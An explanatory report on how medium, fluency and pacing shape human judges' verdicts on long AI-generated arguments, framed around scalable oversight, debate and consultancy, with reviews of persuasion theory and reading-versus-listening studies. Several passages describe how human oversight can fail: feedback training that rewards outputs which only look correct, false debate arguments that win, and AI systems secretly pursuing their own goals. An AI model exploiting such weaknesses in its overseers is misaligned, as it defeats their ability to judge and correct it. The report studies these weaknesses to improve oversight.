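# How presentation changes human judgment of long AI-generated arguments

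## What judges are asked to do and what presentation could change

An argument's presentation is the medium that carries it, how easy it is to take in, and how fast it arrives. Psychologists and education researchers have studied the effects of presentation for decades, mostly with short texts that people wrote. These effects now matter for AI because developers and governments rely on people to judge AI output, some of which is long and outside the reader's expertise. If more people accept an argument when a pleasant voice reads it aloud, their verdicts depend partly on presentation rather than content.

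Rules for high-risk AI often require a human to make the final decision. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. They argue that guidelines and interface messages tell users to review and double-check, but the tools for doing so are almost entirely missing.

### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

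Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. The difficulty begins in training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers show people a model's outputs, record which ones they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more like those. When the people cannot tell good work from bad, the model learns from their mistakes. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who read a model's code and cannot tell whether it will run. In an example from the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, someone asks an AI for a big report on public policy or scientific experiments and does not know enough to say whether the report is correct.

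Most proposals try to turn a hard judgment into an easier one. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In this report, the judge is the person who reads, hears or watches the arguments and decides which conclusion is right, though some researchers use a weaker AI model instead. Proponents hope that each debater will expose flaws the judge would have missed, making a lie harder to defend than to refute. In consultancy, one AI system argues for a single answer, right or wrong, with no opponent, and the judge may question it. Researchers use consultancy mostly as a baseline. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which tests a version without questions, describes consultancy as a simplified form of oversight by human feedback, since the supervisor has no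 critique or competing claim to consider.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each judge chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate, and then chose and rated again. Each of the two debaters had three turns of at most 100 words, a limit meant to hold the judges' attention, so the whole transcript was at most 600 words. A serious argument about whether an AI system is safe would be many times longer.

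### Why some AI work still comes down to judging prose

Plenty of AI output needs no human judge. A program can check a formal proof line by line, and a test suite shows whether code does what the tests require. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that a proof offers a "purely verifiable reward", and that AI systems are better at verifiable work than at other work.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on them, while fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness alone is not much of a problem. People are good at spotting a bus in a photograph, for example, though nobody can state exact rules for doing it. Problems arise with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, the paper's term for fuzzy tasks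 where human judgment of the output is also systematically flawed.

The main example is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers can't settle this by deploying the system where it could do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to decide how much they can infer from each result about the system itself, and combine the results. Suppose an AI system writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is safe. The papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but if they all rest on the same assumption about how such systems behave, and that assumption is wrong, all ten fail. A reviewer could find no fault in any single paper and still be far too confident in the conclusion. No proof checker can weigh this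 evidence, so the assessment is a long prose argument that somebody has to decide whether to believe.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why human approval is weak evidence that a long AI-generated argument is right. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to reviewers, so it removes the errors they catch and leaves the ones people tend to miss. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes, such as the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an aether. But a mistaken safety assessment may lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

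They think debate does not remove the difficulty, because it breaks a big question into smaller ones, some of which are also fuzzy (how relevant is this experiment to that system?), and has no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated. Irving, who proposed debate, is a co-author. He also told 80,000 Hours about an early experiment with human debaters in which a sufficiently complicated false argument could win because neither side could find the flaw.

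In a comment reproduced on the page *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, Jacob Pfau, another co-author, argues that even apparently crisp AI work involves fuzzy judgment throughout. He gives the example of a model writing a codebase, which makes dozens of decisions about structure, what to plot and which patterns to flag. Most of those decisions may matter little. Bowkis and colleagues also argue from reasoning and history, without measuring how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written safety research, and they grant that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Still, it seems hard to dispute that some important conclusions will rest on people's reading of long arguments, and that those people will often be unable to redo the work.

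A judge in that position may rely instead on how the argument comes across. AISI notes that non-experts can assess an expert's trustworthiness from the tone, confidence or crispness of a message, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. It also asks in its agenda whether giving judges more time to reflect would help or hurt. Bowkis and colleagues list interfaces that make review easier as one possible improvement, but they expect such measures to fall short because human judgment is limited.

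### Modality, fluency and pacing

Consider a debate transcript of 5,000 words, and suppose that nobody may change a word of it.

An argument's modality is the medium through which it reaches the judge. A judge could read the argument on paper or on a screen, listen to it in two synthetic voices, or watch a video of two animated speakers presenting it.

Fluency is how easy the argument feels to process, regardless of its merit. Dark type on a white page is easier to read than pale grey type on a patterned one, and a clear recording is easier to follow than a crackling one.

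Pacing is how fast the judge receives the argument and who controls the speed. At 150 words a minute, the audio version lasts about 33 minutes; at one and a half times that speed, it lasts about 22. A pause button lets the judge stop to think about a step, which isn't possible in a live session.

Modality, pacing and fluency are hard to separate in an experiment. Readers can normally set their own speed and look back, while listeners to an uninterrupted recording cannot. A study that compares the two therefore changes both modality and pacing, and perhaps fluency as well if the voice is hard to follow. Speech also adds emphasis and tone, since a narrator has to stress some phrases more than others and a synthetic voice can sound confident about a claim that deserves doubt.

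Changes to wording and length alter the argument itself. Shorter sentences and plainer words make a text easier to read, but a rewrite may also drop a qualification or make a hidden step visible. A longer answer may contain more padding or more evidence, so judges who believe it more may be responding properly to the extra reasons. Added reasons cannot explain a change in belief when the words stay the same. Experiments on wording and length therefore provide less direct evidence about presentation, although they often use AI-written text, which is closer to what overseers read.

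### Four things that presentation could change

Comprehension is what the judge understood. Researchers usually measure it with questions about the content, which range from recalling what a passage says to working out what follows from it. A judge can understand an unsound argument perfectly and still accept it, so a good comprehension score does not guarantee a good verdict.

Credence is the probability a judge gives to a claim. Studies of persuasion mostly measure credence or something close to it, such as agreement on a seven-point scale. Whether a rise in credence is good or bad depends on whether the claim is true.

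Discrimination is how well a judge's verdicts separate sound arguments from unsound ones. To measure it, researchers need arguments of both kinds and have to know which is which. This is easy with logic puzzles but hard with safety assessments.

Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right. About 80% of the claims to which a well-calibrated judge gives 80% are true. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) shows the usual method, which is to sort judgments into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Perfect calibration falls on the diagonal. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) collects probabilities from its judges and summarises the gap between confidence and accuracy in a single number, the expected calibration error.

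A judge can be good at calibration and bad at discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose half of a set of claims are true. A judge who gives every claim 50% is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish true claims from false ones at all. Another judge, who gives 99% to every true claim and 90% to every false one, ranks all the true claims above the false ones but is badly overconfident about the false ones. Some studies report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower is better, and the judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Because the Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, an improved score does not by itself show which of them improved.

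### Reading the numbers

Researchers measure these outcomes on many different scales, so they compare results using the standardised difference, written d or g. It is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The g version includes a small correction for small samples. Suppose readers average 14 out of 20 on a comprehension test, listeners average 13, and the standard deviation is 4 points in each group. Then d is 1/4, or 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that the average reader does better than about 60% of listeners, so the two groups overlap heavily.

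A judge can accept more sound arguments simply by accepting more of everything, so discrimination has to be measured separately from the overall tendency to accept. Signal detection theory does this by assuming that each argument seems convincing to the judge to some degree, that sound arguments seem more convincing on average than unsound ones, and that the judge accepts any argument above a certain threshold. The sensitivity index, d′, measures discrimination as the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread around them. It is a kind of standardised difference, but between sound and unsound arguments rather than between groups of people. The criterion, c, gives the position of the threshold. A value of zero means the judge leans neither way, and a negative value means the judge leans towards accepting.

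Both come from two acceptance rates. Let H be the share of sound arguments that judges accept and F the share of unsound ones. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In an invented example, judges who read arguments accept 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. Judges who listen to the same arguments accept 90% and 60%. For text, d′ is 0.842 − (−0.253), or about 1.10, and c is −½ (0.842 − 0.253), or about −0.29. For audio, d′ is 1.282 − 0.253, or about 1.03, and c is −½ (1.282 + 0.253), or about −0.77.

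| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of sound arguments | 80% | 90% |
| Acceptance of unsound arguments | 40% | 60% |
| Acceptance overall, with equal numbers of each | 60% | 75% |
| Correct verdicts, with equal numbers of each | 70% | 65% |
| Sensitivity index d′ | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Criterion c | −0.29 | −0.77 |

Listeners believe the arguments considerably more often than readers do, but they are almost as good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. A study that recorded only belief would find that audio persuades, while one that recorded only correct verdicts would find that audio lowers accuracy by five points, but not why. Nearly all of that loss comes from listeners' lower threshold for accepting an argument. If both groups used a neutral threshold, readers would be right about 71% of the time and listeners about 70%. A warning that half the arguments are unsound might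 correct a low threshold, but it would do little for judges who could not tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

Studies of AI debate report the share of correct verdicts more often than d′. For instance, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compares individual judges in consultancy by averaging their accuracy with correct consultants and with incorrect ones, the same calculation that produced the 70% and 65% above. Averaging keeps an uneven mix of correct and incorrect consultants from distorting the comparison, but calculating d′ and c requires the two separate figures.

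The example also shows why long arguments are expensive to study. Suppose researchers collected one independent verdict on each of 100 sound and 100 unsound arguments in each medium. The standard error of the difference in d′ would be about 0.29, four times the difference itself, though the shift in the criterion would be clear, at more than three standard errors. If each argument ran to 5,000 words and took 20 minutes to read or 33 to hear, the 400 verdicts would take nearly 180 hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in d′ of 0.07 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 13,000 arguments of each kind in each medium. The same money buys far more verdicts on hundred-word arguments, so most of the available evidence comes from short material.

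## Theories of why the form of an argument would affect belief

Whether findings about short messages apply to a 5,000-word argument depends on why presentation affects belief. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, mostly with speeches, advertisements and short factual statements in mind, and these lead to different expectations for long arguments. For example, the effect should grow with length if listeners believe less because they lose track of hard material, but it may be as strong after two minutes as after thirty if they believe more because they like the speaker's voice.

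### Reception and yielding

In the late 1960s the social psychologist William McGuire described persuasion as a chain of steps. A person has to pay attention to a message, understand it, and yield to what they have understood. McGuire grouped attention and understanding together as reception, which gives the formula

P(persuasion) = P(reception) × P(yielding, given reception)

Chaiken (1975), in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, applied this model to text, audio and video. She expected text to give the best reception, because readers can reread and set their own pace, but only when the material is difficult. She expected video to produce the most yielding, then audio, then text.

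Chaiken argues that viewers and listeners may accept an argument more readily than readers because they can't go back over a doubtful point, and the speaker's voice and gestures may distract them from criticising it. She cites a 1935 study in which people more often claimed to recognise made-up words when they heard them than when they read them. In a 1968 study, people who watched an interview were worse at spotting lies than people who only heard it or read the transcript. A voice and a face also give a speaker more ways to seem competent and likeable, but a hesitant speaker might do better on paper.

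A hypothetical example shows how a medium can lower reception but increase yielding. Suppose 90% of people take in an easy message in either medium, and 30% of those people yield to the text and 40% to the video. Text then persuades 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the audience, and video persuades 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. With a hard message, suppose 80% take in the text but only 50% take in the video. If the yielding rates stay the same, text now persuades more people, with 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% against 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% for video. At these yielding rates, video persuades more people whenever its reception is more than three-quarters of text's.

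Length could have the same effect as difficulty. Suppose an argument persuades only people who follow every step, and 98% of readers and 95% of viewers follow each one. Suppose also that video persuades 40% of the people who follow the whole argument, and text persuades 30%. After five steps, 90% of readers and 77% of viewers are still following, and video persuades more people overall (31% against 27%). After twenty steps, 67% of readers and 36% of viewers are still following, and text persuades more (20% against 14%). Text overtakes video at the tenth step. A result from a two-minute clip could therefore reverse in a half-hour presentation, even if no single step were harder.

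Attention may also matter more outside the laboratory. Chaiken could treat reception as comprehension alone because her participants were a captive audience. Someone reviewing a tenth safety paper in a day is not captive, and nothing in the model implies that one medium would hold that person's attention better than another.

The main objection is that nobody can observe yielding directly. As Chaiken acknowledges, researchers usually infer it from how much people understood and how far their opinions moved. Earlier studies had mostly found speech more persuasive than text, although people understood it less well, so McGuire concluded that speech must produce more yielding. This kind of reasoning could explain almost any result. Chaiken's own experiment produced the predicted reversal but little direct evidence that yielding differed.

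In the formula, better reception raises belief as long as yielding stays the same. When an argument is unsound, yielding probably falls as reception improves, because a judge who follows the argument closely is more likely to see the gap in it. The model is also of limited use for oversight, because it was built to explain how strongly people believe an argument and explains little about how well they tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

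### Two routes to persuasion

People also accept conclusions without following the argument. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) distinguishes a central route, in which people think carefully about the merits of a case, from a peripheral route, in which they are swayed by a "peripheral cue", such as an attractive speaker. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) draws a similar line between systematic processing of the arguments and heuristic processing, which relies on simple rules such as "experts are usually right". A peripheral cue can change whether someone accepts the conclusion without changing what they understood, a possibility that McGuire's formula leaves out.

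Chaiken explains the choice between using simple rules and scrutinising arguments as a trade-off between effort and reliability. Simple rules save effort, but people who rely on them too much will wrongly accept or reject some conclusions that they would have judged correctly after scrutiny. She therefore expected people to scrutinise arguments when the accuracy of their opinion mattered to them.

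To test this, she recruited 207 students to read an interview with a university administrator, who either praised undergraduates or insulted them and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and others a different one. Those expecting to discuss the same topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likeability made no difference. The other students' opinions were affected by likeability but not by the number of arguments.

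Chaiken's students could presumably follow the arguments when they wanted to, but an overseer may care a great deal about the answer and still lack the expertise to check it. Petty and Cacioppo expect such a person to do whatever checking is possible and then, perhaps, to fall back on cues. They compare this to a multiple-choice exam, where a student who doesn't know the material may still think carefully, but about which letter has come up too often rather than about the question. If so, high stakes alone would not keep a confident tone from swaying an overseer who can't check the answer.

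This account implies that cues influence readers more when a long argument takes more effort to check. Petty and Cacioppo argue that when people scrutinize arguments less, they have more trouble seeing the strengths of good ones and the flaws of bad ones. In signal detection terms, this is a lower d′, meaning they are less able to tell good arguments from bad. A confident delivery would also lower their threshold for accepting both sound and unsound arguments, unless sound arguments were delivered more confidently.

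People may treat an argument's length as a reason to believe it. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites an experiment in which people who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. But the number of arguments made no difference to the less involved students in Chaiken's experiment, so it is uncertain how readily people rely on length.

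Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that cues and arguments are two kinds of evidence that people use in the same way, rather than through two separate routes. In both cases, people apply a general rule to a particular fact. One person might reason that anything that harms the ozone layer should be banned and that the refrigerant freon harms it, so freon should be banned. Another might reason that experts are right and that Dr Smith is an expert, so Dr Smith is right about freon. According to Kruglanski and Thompson, the influence of either kind of evidence depends on how relevant it seems and how much work it takes to process. An overloaded judge would ignore a long account of a speaker's credentials as readily as a long technical argument, but a short, clear argument could influence that judge as much as any cue. If this theory is right, a protocol that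 isolates the decisive step and states it briefly could help judges a lot.

Research on these models may also reveal little about soundness. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken point out that Petty and Cacioppo did not separate how desirable a policy's claimed effects are from how probable they are, although both make an argument for the policy stronger. A careful reader who prefers "this will save thousands of lives" to "this will save some paper" is responding to desirability, but a judge of an AI system's safety needs to assess probability.

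The elaboration likelihood model is also hard to falsify, because Petty and Cacioppo allow the same feature to act as an argument, a cue, or a reason to think harder. Critics have also attacked the wider group of theories that divide thinking into two types. Petty, Wegener and Briñol (2023) argue in reply, in *How research on persuasion can inform dual-process models of judgment*, that the persuasion models avoid many of the usual criticisms. For instance, Petty and Cacioppo described scrutiny as a matter of degree from the start.

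### Ease as a sign of truth

A judge can also rely on how easy an argument is to read or listen to. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, lists five things people consider when deciding whether a claim is true: whether it fits with what they already know, whether it is coherent, whether there is evidence for it, whether other people accept it, and whether its source is credible. They can examine each one in detail or go by how easy the claim is to process, and ease makes a favourable answer more likely on all five.

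Treating ease of processing as a sign of truth can be reasonable. Familiar material is easier to process than new material, and a coherent message is easier to follow than one that contradicts itself. People may learn from experience to use this cue if the true things they meet tend to be easier to process than the false ones.

People can misjudge a text because they notice that it is hard to follow more readily than they notice why. The argument may be incoherent, the light may be poor or the reader may be tired, and these difficulties feel much alike. Schwarz describes an experiment in which people who read exercise instructions in a hard-to-read typeface expected the exercise itself to be more demanding than other readers did.

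People discount a feeling of ease or difficulty when they trace it to something irrelevant. For example, a judge who notices that a recording crackles may stop counting the difficulty of listening against the speaker. Ease that doesn't reflect an argument's quality could be harder to correct for, because nothing about a smooth paragraph prompts readers to ask why it is smooth. People also rely less on the feeling when they have other relevant information in mind and are motivated and able to use it.

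Fluency could therefore matter less in a long argument, which gives the judge much more information than a single sentence of trivia does, if the judge can evaluate that information. Schwarz also notes that changes in fluency influence people more than a constant level does, so an hour of uniformly polished prose might have little effect. In a debate between a smooth writer and a clumsy one, however, the judge sees the contrast throughout. Debate could then be more vulnerable to differences in fluency than consultancy, where the judge hears only one side.

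This account doesn't explain well how people would learn that ease goes with truth. In experiments, people find statements they know to be true easier to read than statements they know to be false, but the difference disappears when they don't know which are which. Ease seems to depend on what a person already believes, which makes it a poor guide to truth in an unfamiliar field. It would be an even poorer guide if an AI system wrote equally smooth prose for right and wrong answers. Some psychologists also doubt that ease causes belief. They think a statement is convincing when it connects with many consistent associations in memory, and that the feeling of ease is a by-product.

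### Speech that vanishes as the listener hears it

People hold and combine information in working memory, which can keep only a few unfamiliar items at a time. Written text reduces how much they have to remember. Chaiken notes that readers can look ahead, check back and regroup the words, while listeners must rely on their memory of the context to interpret a phrase. Educational psychologists call the listeners' disadvantage the transient information effect.

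A safety argument might define "deception" narrowly near the beginning and use the word more broadly twenty minutes later. A reader who suspects the switch can go back and compare the two passages, but a listener has to remember the exact wording of the definition while the speaker continues. The listener's disadvantage should therefore depend less on the argument's total length than on the distance between the steps that have to be compared, and a long list of independent points would cause little trouble.

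Speech can also be too slow. Chaiken quotes a rough estimate that people speak at about 125 words a minute but could think at 400 to 600. Listeners therefore have spare time in easy passages and may think about something else. A fixed speed could bore a listener in easy passages and still be too fast for the same listener to follow in hard ones.

The transience account makes clearer predictions about comprehension than about belief. A listener who can no longer follow an argument may reject its conclusion, or may accept it because they missed a flaw. The account also assumes that readers go back and reread earlier steps. Someone who reads a long transcript once, straight through, relies on memory for the early steps almost as much as a listener does.

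In experiments by Janet Geipel and Boaz Keysar, listeners gave more intuitive answers than readers. As a rival explanation, they propose that speech itself prompts intuitive thinking and writing prompts analytic thinking, perhaps because of how people learn and use the two. Children pick up speech in conversation and learn to read later, mostly at school. Almost everyone shares this history, so the explanation is hard to test. People who have done their analytic work by ear for years, such as blind lawyers who use screen readers, would make an informative comparison. If habit explains the difference between listening and reading, it should be smaller for them.

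### Where the accounts disagree

All of these explanations could be partly right. They often lead to the same prediction for a sound argument, which is that people will believe it less if it is harder to take in. Their predictions differ more for unsound arguments. Suppose researchers add background noise to a recording of a flawed argument. If belief depends on reception or on ease, listeners should believe the argument less. If the noise mainly stops them from noticing the flaw, they should believe it more. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a 1976 experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock in which distraction made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive. That favours the explanation based on scrutiny, at least for weaknesses that an undistracted person would have noticed. An undistracted judge may well miss the flaws in a long AI-generated argument, in which case noise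 could not increase belief by hiding them.

Other changes to the judge's situation should also produce different results depending on which account is right:

| Change | Reception and yielding | Two routes | Fluency | Transience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers warn judges that the voice or typeface is irrelevant | Yielding may fall, but understanding stays the same | That cue loses influence, though judges who cannot check the argument may turn to another | The effect of ease shrinks | No change |
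| The verdict matters more to the judge | Reception improves if attention was the problem | Cues lose influence, but only for judges able to check the argument | Ease matters less if the judge has other information to use | Little change |
| Listeners can pause, rewind and read a transcript | Understanding improves, and speech may keep its advantage in yielding | Checking costs less, so cues lose influence | Little change, unless listening also feels easier | Most of the readers' advantage disappears |

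Letting listeners pause and rewind would also help to separate the transience account from Geipel and Keysar's. If speech itself encourages intuition, listeners should still reason less analytically than readers even when they control the playback. They should also do so when the material is a single short sentence, which puts almost no load on memory.

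## Experiments on comprehension in print, on screen and in audio

The transience account predicts that listeners who can't pause or rewind will do worse than readers on questions that require connecting distant parts of a text. Education researchers have compared reading with listening in dozens of experiments, but have almost never let listeners pause. They have also compared paper with screens, but the words stay in front of the reader on both, so any difference needs another explanation.

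Much of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments into an average standardised difference. Researchers also check whether the difference is larger in some kinds of study than in others, for example in studies with a time limit than in those without one. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the time limit, because the two groups of studies may also differ in other ways.

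### Paper and screens

*Don't throw away your printed books* (Delgado, Vargas and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies from 2000 to 2017 in which people read closely matching texts on paper or on a screen and then answered comprehension questions. The studies had 171,055 participants, 165,778 of them in four large studies. On average, people understood the text better on paper (g = 0.21). The result was the same whether different people read in each medium or the same people read in both, and leaving out the four large studies hardly changed it. Results varied widely between studies. Delgado and colleagues estimated that the true difference in a new population could plausibly lie between 0.56 in favour of paper and 0.14 in favour of screens.

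Time limits explained a little of this variation. The advantage of paper was 0.26 in studies that limited reading time, but only 0.09 when readers set their own pace, which is too small to distinguish from zero with these data. The kind of text explained more. Paper had an advantage of 0.27 for informational texts and none for stories, though only seven comparisons used stories alone. *Reading from paper compared to screens* (Clinton, 2019) also found a small advantage for paper, which may apply only to texts that explain or inform. According to The Hechinger Report's *Evidence increases for reading on paper instead of screens* (2019), 29 of the 33 laboratory studies in Clinton's analysis favoured paper.

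Delgado and colleagues suggest that people get used to skimming short messages on screens and carry the habit over to longer texts, an idea known as the shallowing hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a time limit would make skimming seem acceptable. Skimming would also harm comprehension more for expository texts than for stories, because expository texts have harder vocabulary and a more complex structure and draw less on everyday knowledge. Experiments that varied the time limit directly support the claim about time limits, but the claim about expository texts has less support. Of three studies that varied both the medium and the kind of text, only one found that the advantage of paper depended on the kind of text.

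The hypothesis has also failed other tests. A skimming habit should do more harm in long texts, which demand sustained attention, yet Delgado and colleagues found an advantage for paper of 0.25 in texts under 1,000 words and 0.22 in longer ones. Interest in a topic should make people skim less, but Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues, in *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper*, review three studies of undergraduates in which interest made no difference to the gap. The result for length is mildly reassuring for people who read long AI-generated arguments on a screen, but a text counted as long if it had 1,000 words, a fifth the length of a 5,000-word debate transcript.

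Most older studies used computers, but Salmerón and colleagues pooled 49 studies of tablets, e-readers and other handheld devices, with about 163,000 participants. Comprehension was better on paper by 0.11 standard deviations when different people read in each medium and by 0.10 when the same people read in both. A difference of 0.1 means the average paper reader scores above 54% of device readers, compared with 50% if the medium made no difference. In some of the analyses, the gap was larger for undergraduates than for schoolchildren.

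For an overseer with plenty of time, printing out a transcript would probably improve comprehension only slightly. It could even be a mistake, because Delgado and colleagues left out studies in which the screen version had hyperlinks or other features that paper lacks, so their comparison doesn't measure any benefit from those features. For example, a judge who suspects that an argument uses "deception" in two senses can search a file for every use of the word. Clinton, in the Learning Scientists post *Reading From Screens Compared To Paper*, adds that electronic texts can include comprehension checks with feedback, and sees no reason to give up e-readers.

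### Overconfidence on screens

People who read on screen also tend to overestimate how much they understood. Delgado and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Rakefet Ackerman, one of their co-authors, and Tirza Lauterman. Participants studied texts on paper or on a computer, predicted the percentage of questions they would get right, and then took a multiple-choice test. With unlimited time, the two groups scored about the same. Under time pressure, the screen group scored lower and was more overconfident, and only the paper group became more efficient. Clinton found, across many studies, that people judge their own performance more accurately after reading on paper.

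A judge who wrongly believes they have followed an argument has no reason to reread it or ask a question. In a 2011 experiment by Ackerman and Morris Goldsmith, people reading on paper divided their study time according to how well they thought they were learning, while those reading on screen did so less consistently.

People can do worse on screen than on paper even with very short texts. Sidi and colleagues (2017) gave people logic problems that averaged 77 words and needed no scrolling. When time was short, people working on a screen did worse than people using paper. They also did worse with plenty of time if the researchers presented the task as preliminary. A first-pass review of an AI system's work could easily feel preliminary to a reviewer who knows someone else will check it later.

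In some of these experiments, the gap in scores and overconfidence disappeared, even under a time limit, when researchers asked participants to write keywords summarising the text or told them that the task was a central one. Judges of AI arguments could do something similar before giving a verdict, with almost no extra effort. However, Lauterman and Ackerman found in 2014 that such methods worked only for people who already preferred reading on screens.

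These studies measure participants' confidence in their test scores, not their confidence that a conclusion is true. A judge could overestimate how well they understand an argument and still give its conclusion a well-calibrated probability because they know the subject is hard.

### Reading and listening

Clinton, who now publishes as Clinton-Lisell, later compared reading with listening in *Listening Ears or Reading Eyes* (2021), which pooled 46 studies with 4,687 participants. Reading had an overall advantage with an effect size of 0.07, which was not statistically significant. Readers who set their own pace had an advantage of 0.13, which was barely significant (p = .049). When experimenters controlled how fast the text appeared, listeners did better by 0.32, but this estimate was so imprecise that the true difference could well be zero.

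The type of question made more difference. Readers and listeners scored almost the same on literal questions, which ask what a passage says (g = −0.01), but readers scored higher on inferential questions, which ask what follows from it (g = 0.36). On inferential questions, the average reader scored higher than about 64% of listeners.

This pattern fits the transience account. Listeners can report what they heard but have more trouble combining pieces of it, which a judge of a long argument has to do constantly. A judge who listens to a debate could therefore pass a simple recall test and still have a weaker grasp of how the steps connect.

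In a later experiment, *Text Comprehension Across Print and Audio*, Singh (2023) had 130 undergraduates read and listen to texts, and recorded their screens. They did equally well in print and audio on questions about recall and inference, but better in print on a question about the main idea. This result is partly consistent with the meta-analysis, because identifying a main idea also requires people to combine information from across a text, but Singh measured it with a single question. Some listeners sped up the audio, so they had some control over the pace. Singh also sorted the listeners into three groups by their habits and behaviour, and called two of them "inattentive" and "inconsistently attentive".

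None of the studies in Clinton-Lisell's meta-analysis let listeners set their own pace, so the disadvantage of listening may be smaller than 0.36 for a judge who can pause and rewind. Such a judge would still have to notice that a passage needed a second hearing, and finding it in a recording takes longer than glancing up a page.

### Adding a voice to the text

A judge could also read a transcript while hearing it read aloud. Some psychologists expect this to help comprehension, because people process sights and sounds through partly separate channels and can take in more by using both. Others expect it to hurt, because processing the same words twice takes up working memory without adding information.

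*Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?* (Clinton-Lisell, 2023) combined 30 studies with 1,945 participants. Adding audio improved comprehension by an average effect size of 0.18. The benefit was 0.41 in studies where experimenters controlled the reading-only group's pace, and an unreliable 0.06 where that group set its own pace. A time limit alone made no clear difference to the benefit. This suggests that audio helps people who can't look back at earlier sentences, perhaps by giving them a second chance to catch words they missed.

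In many of these studies the recording set the pace, so adding audio also gave people less control, which may explain some of the bad results. In a 1985 experiment with 48 college students, those who read at their own speed did much better on inferential questions than those who followed a recording (a difference of 0.66), though the two conditions were about equal on the gist. In two small studies of children, however, struggling readers gained a lot from audio. Clinton-Lisell notes that people with both text and audio went back less than people with text alone, so a replay button may do little unless someone encourages judges to use it.

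The table gives each advantage as a g value and as the percentage of the comparison group that the average member of the first group would outscore. "Restricted" means a time limit in the first row and an imposed reading pace in the other two.

| Comparison | Overall | Readers set their own pace | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper against screen | 0.21 (58%) | 0.09 (54%) | 0.26 (60%) |
| Reading against listening | 0.07 (53%) | 0.13 (55%) | −0.32 (37%) |
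| Reading with audio against reading alone | 0.18 (57%) | 0.06 (52%) | 0.41 (66%) |

All three differences are small when readers control their own pace. So an overseer who can read a transcript at their own pace gains little, on average, from reading it on paper or hearing it read aloud as they read.

### AI-generated podcasts

Recent trials have tested audio that AI systems both write and speak, usually made with Google's NotebookLM. The tool turns a document into a conversation in which two synthetic voices introduce the topic, discuss the key points and clarify terms, according to the study protocol *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts Versus Traditional Reading for Learning From Medical Articles*. A trial comparing such a podcast with the original document therefore changes the wording, length and choice of material as well as the medium.

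*PAIGE* (Do, Shafqat and colleagues, 2024) tested 180 US college students on one chapter each from a philosophy, psychology or government textbook. One group read the chapter for 11 minutes, a second heard an AI-generated podcast of about the same length, and a third heard a podcast tailored to each student's degree subject and interests. One tailored podcast explained psychological rewards using the example of tickets to a K-pop concert. On a ten-question test, averaged across the three subjects, readers scored 6.0, listeners to the ordinary podcast scored 5.6, and listeners to the tailored podcast scored 6.6.

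Students rated both podcasts as more appealing than the textbook, but these ratings did not correlate with their test scores. The tailored podcast was reliably better than the textbook only in philosophy. Do and colleagues concluded that its benefit depends on the academic subject, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about .06, not below .01 as they state, so the differences between subjects may be due to chance. The tailored podcast also used different examples from the ordinary one, so its higher scores are evidence about content rather than audio. The fixed 11 minutes may also have lowered the textbook readers' scores if it was too short to finish the chapter.

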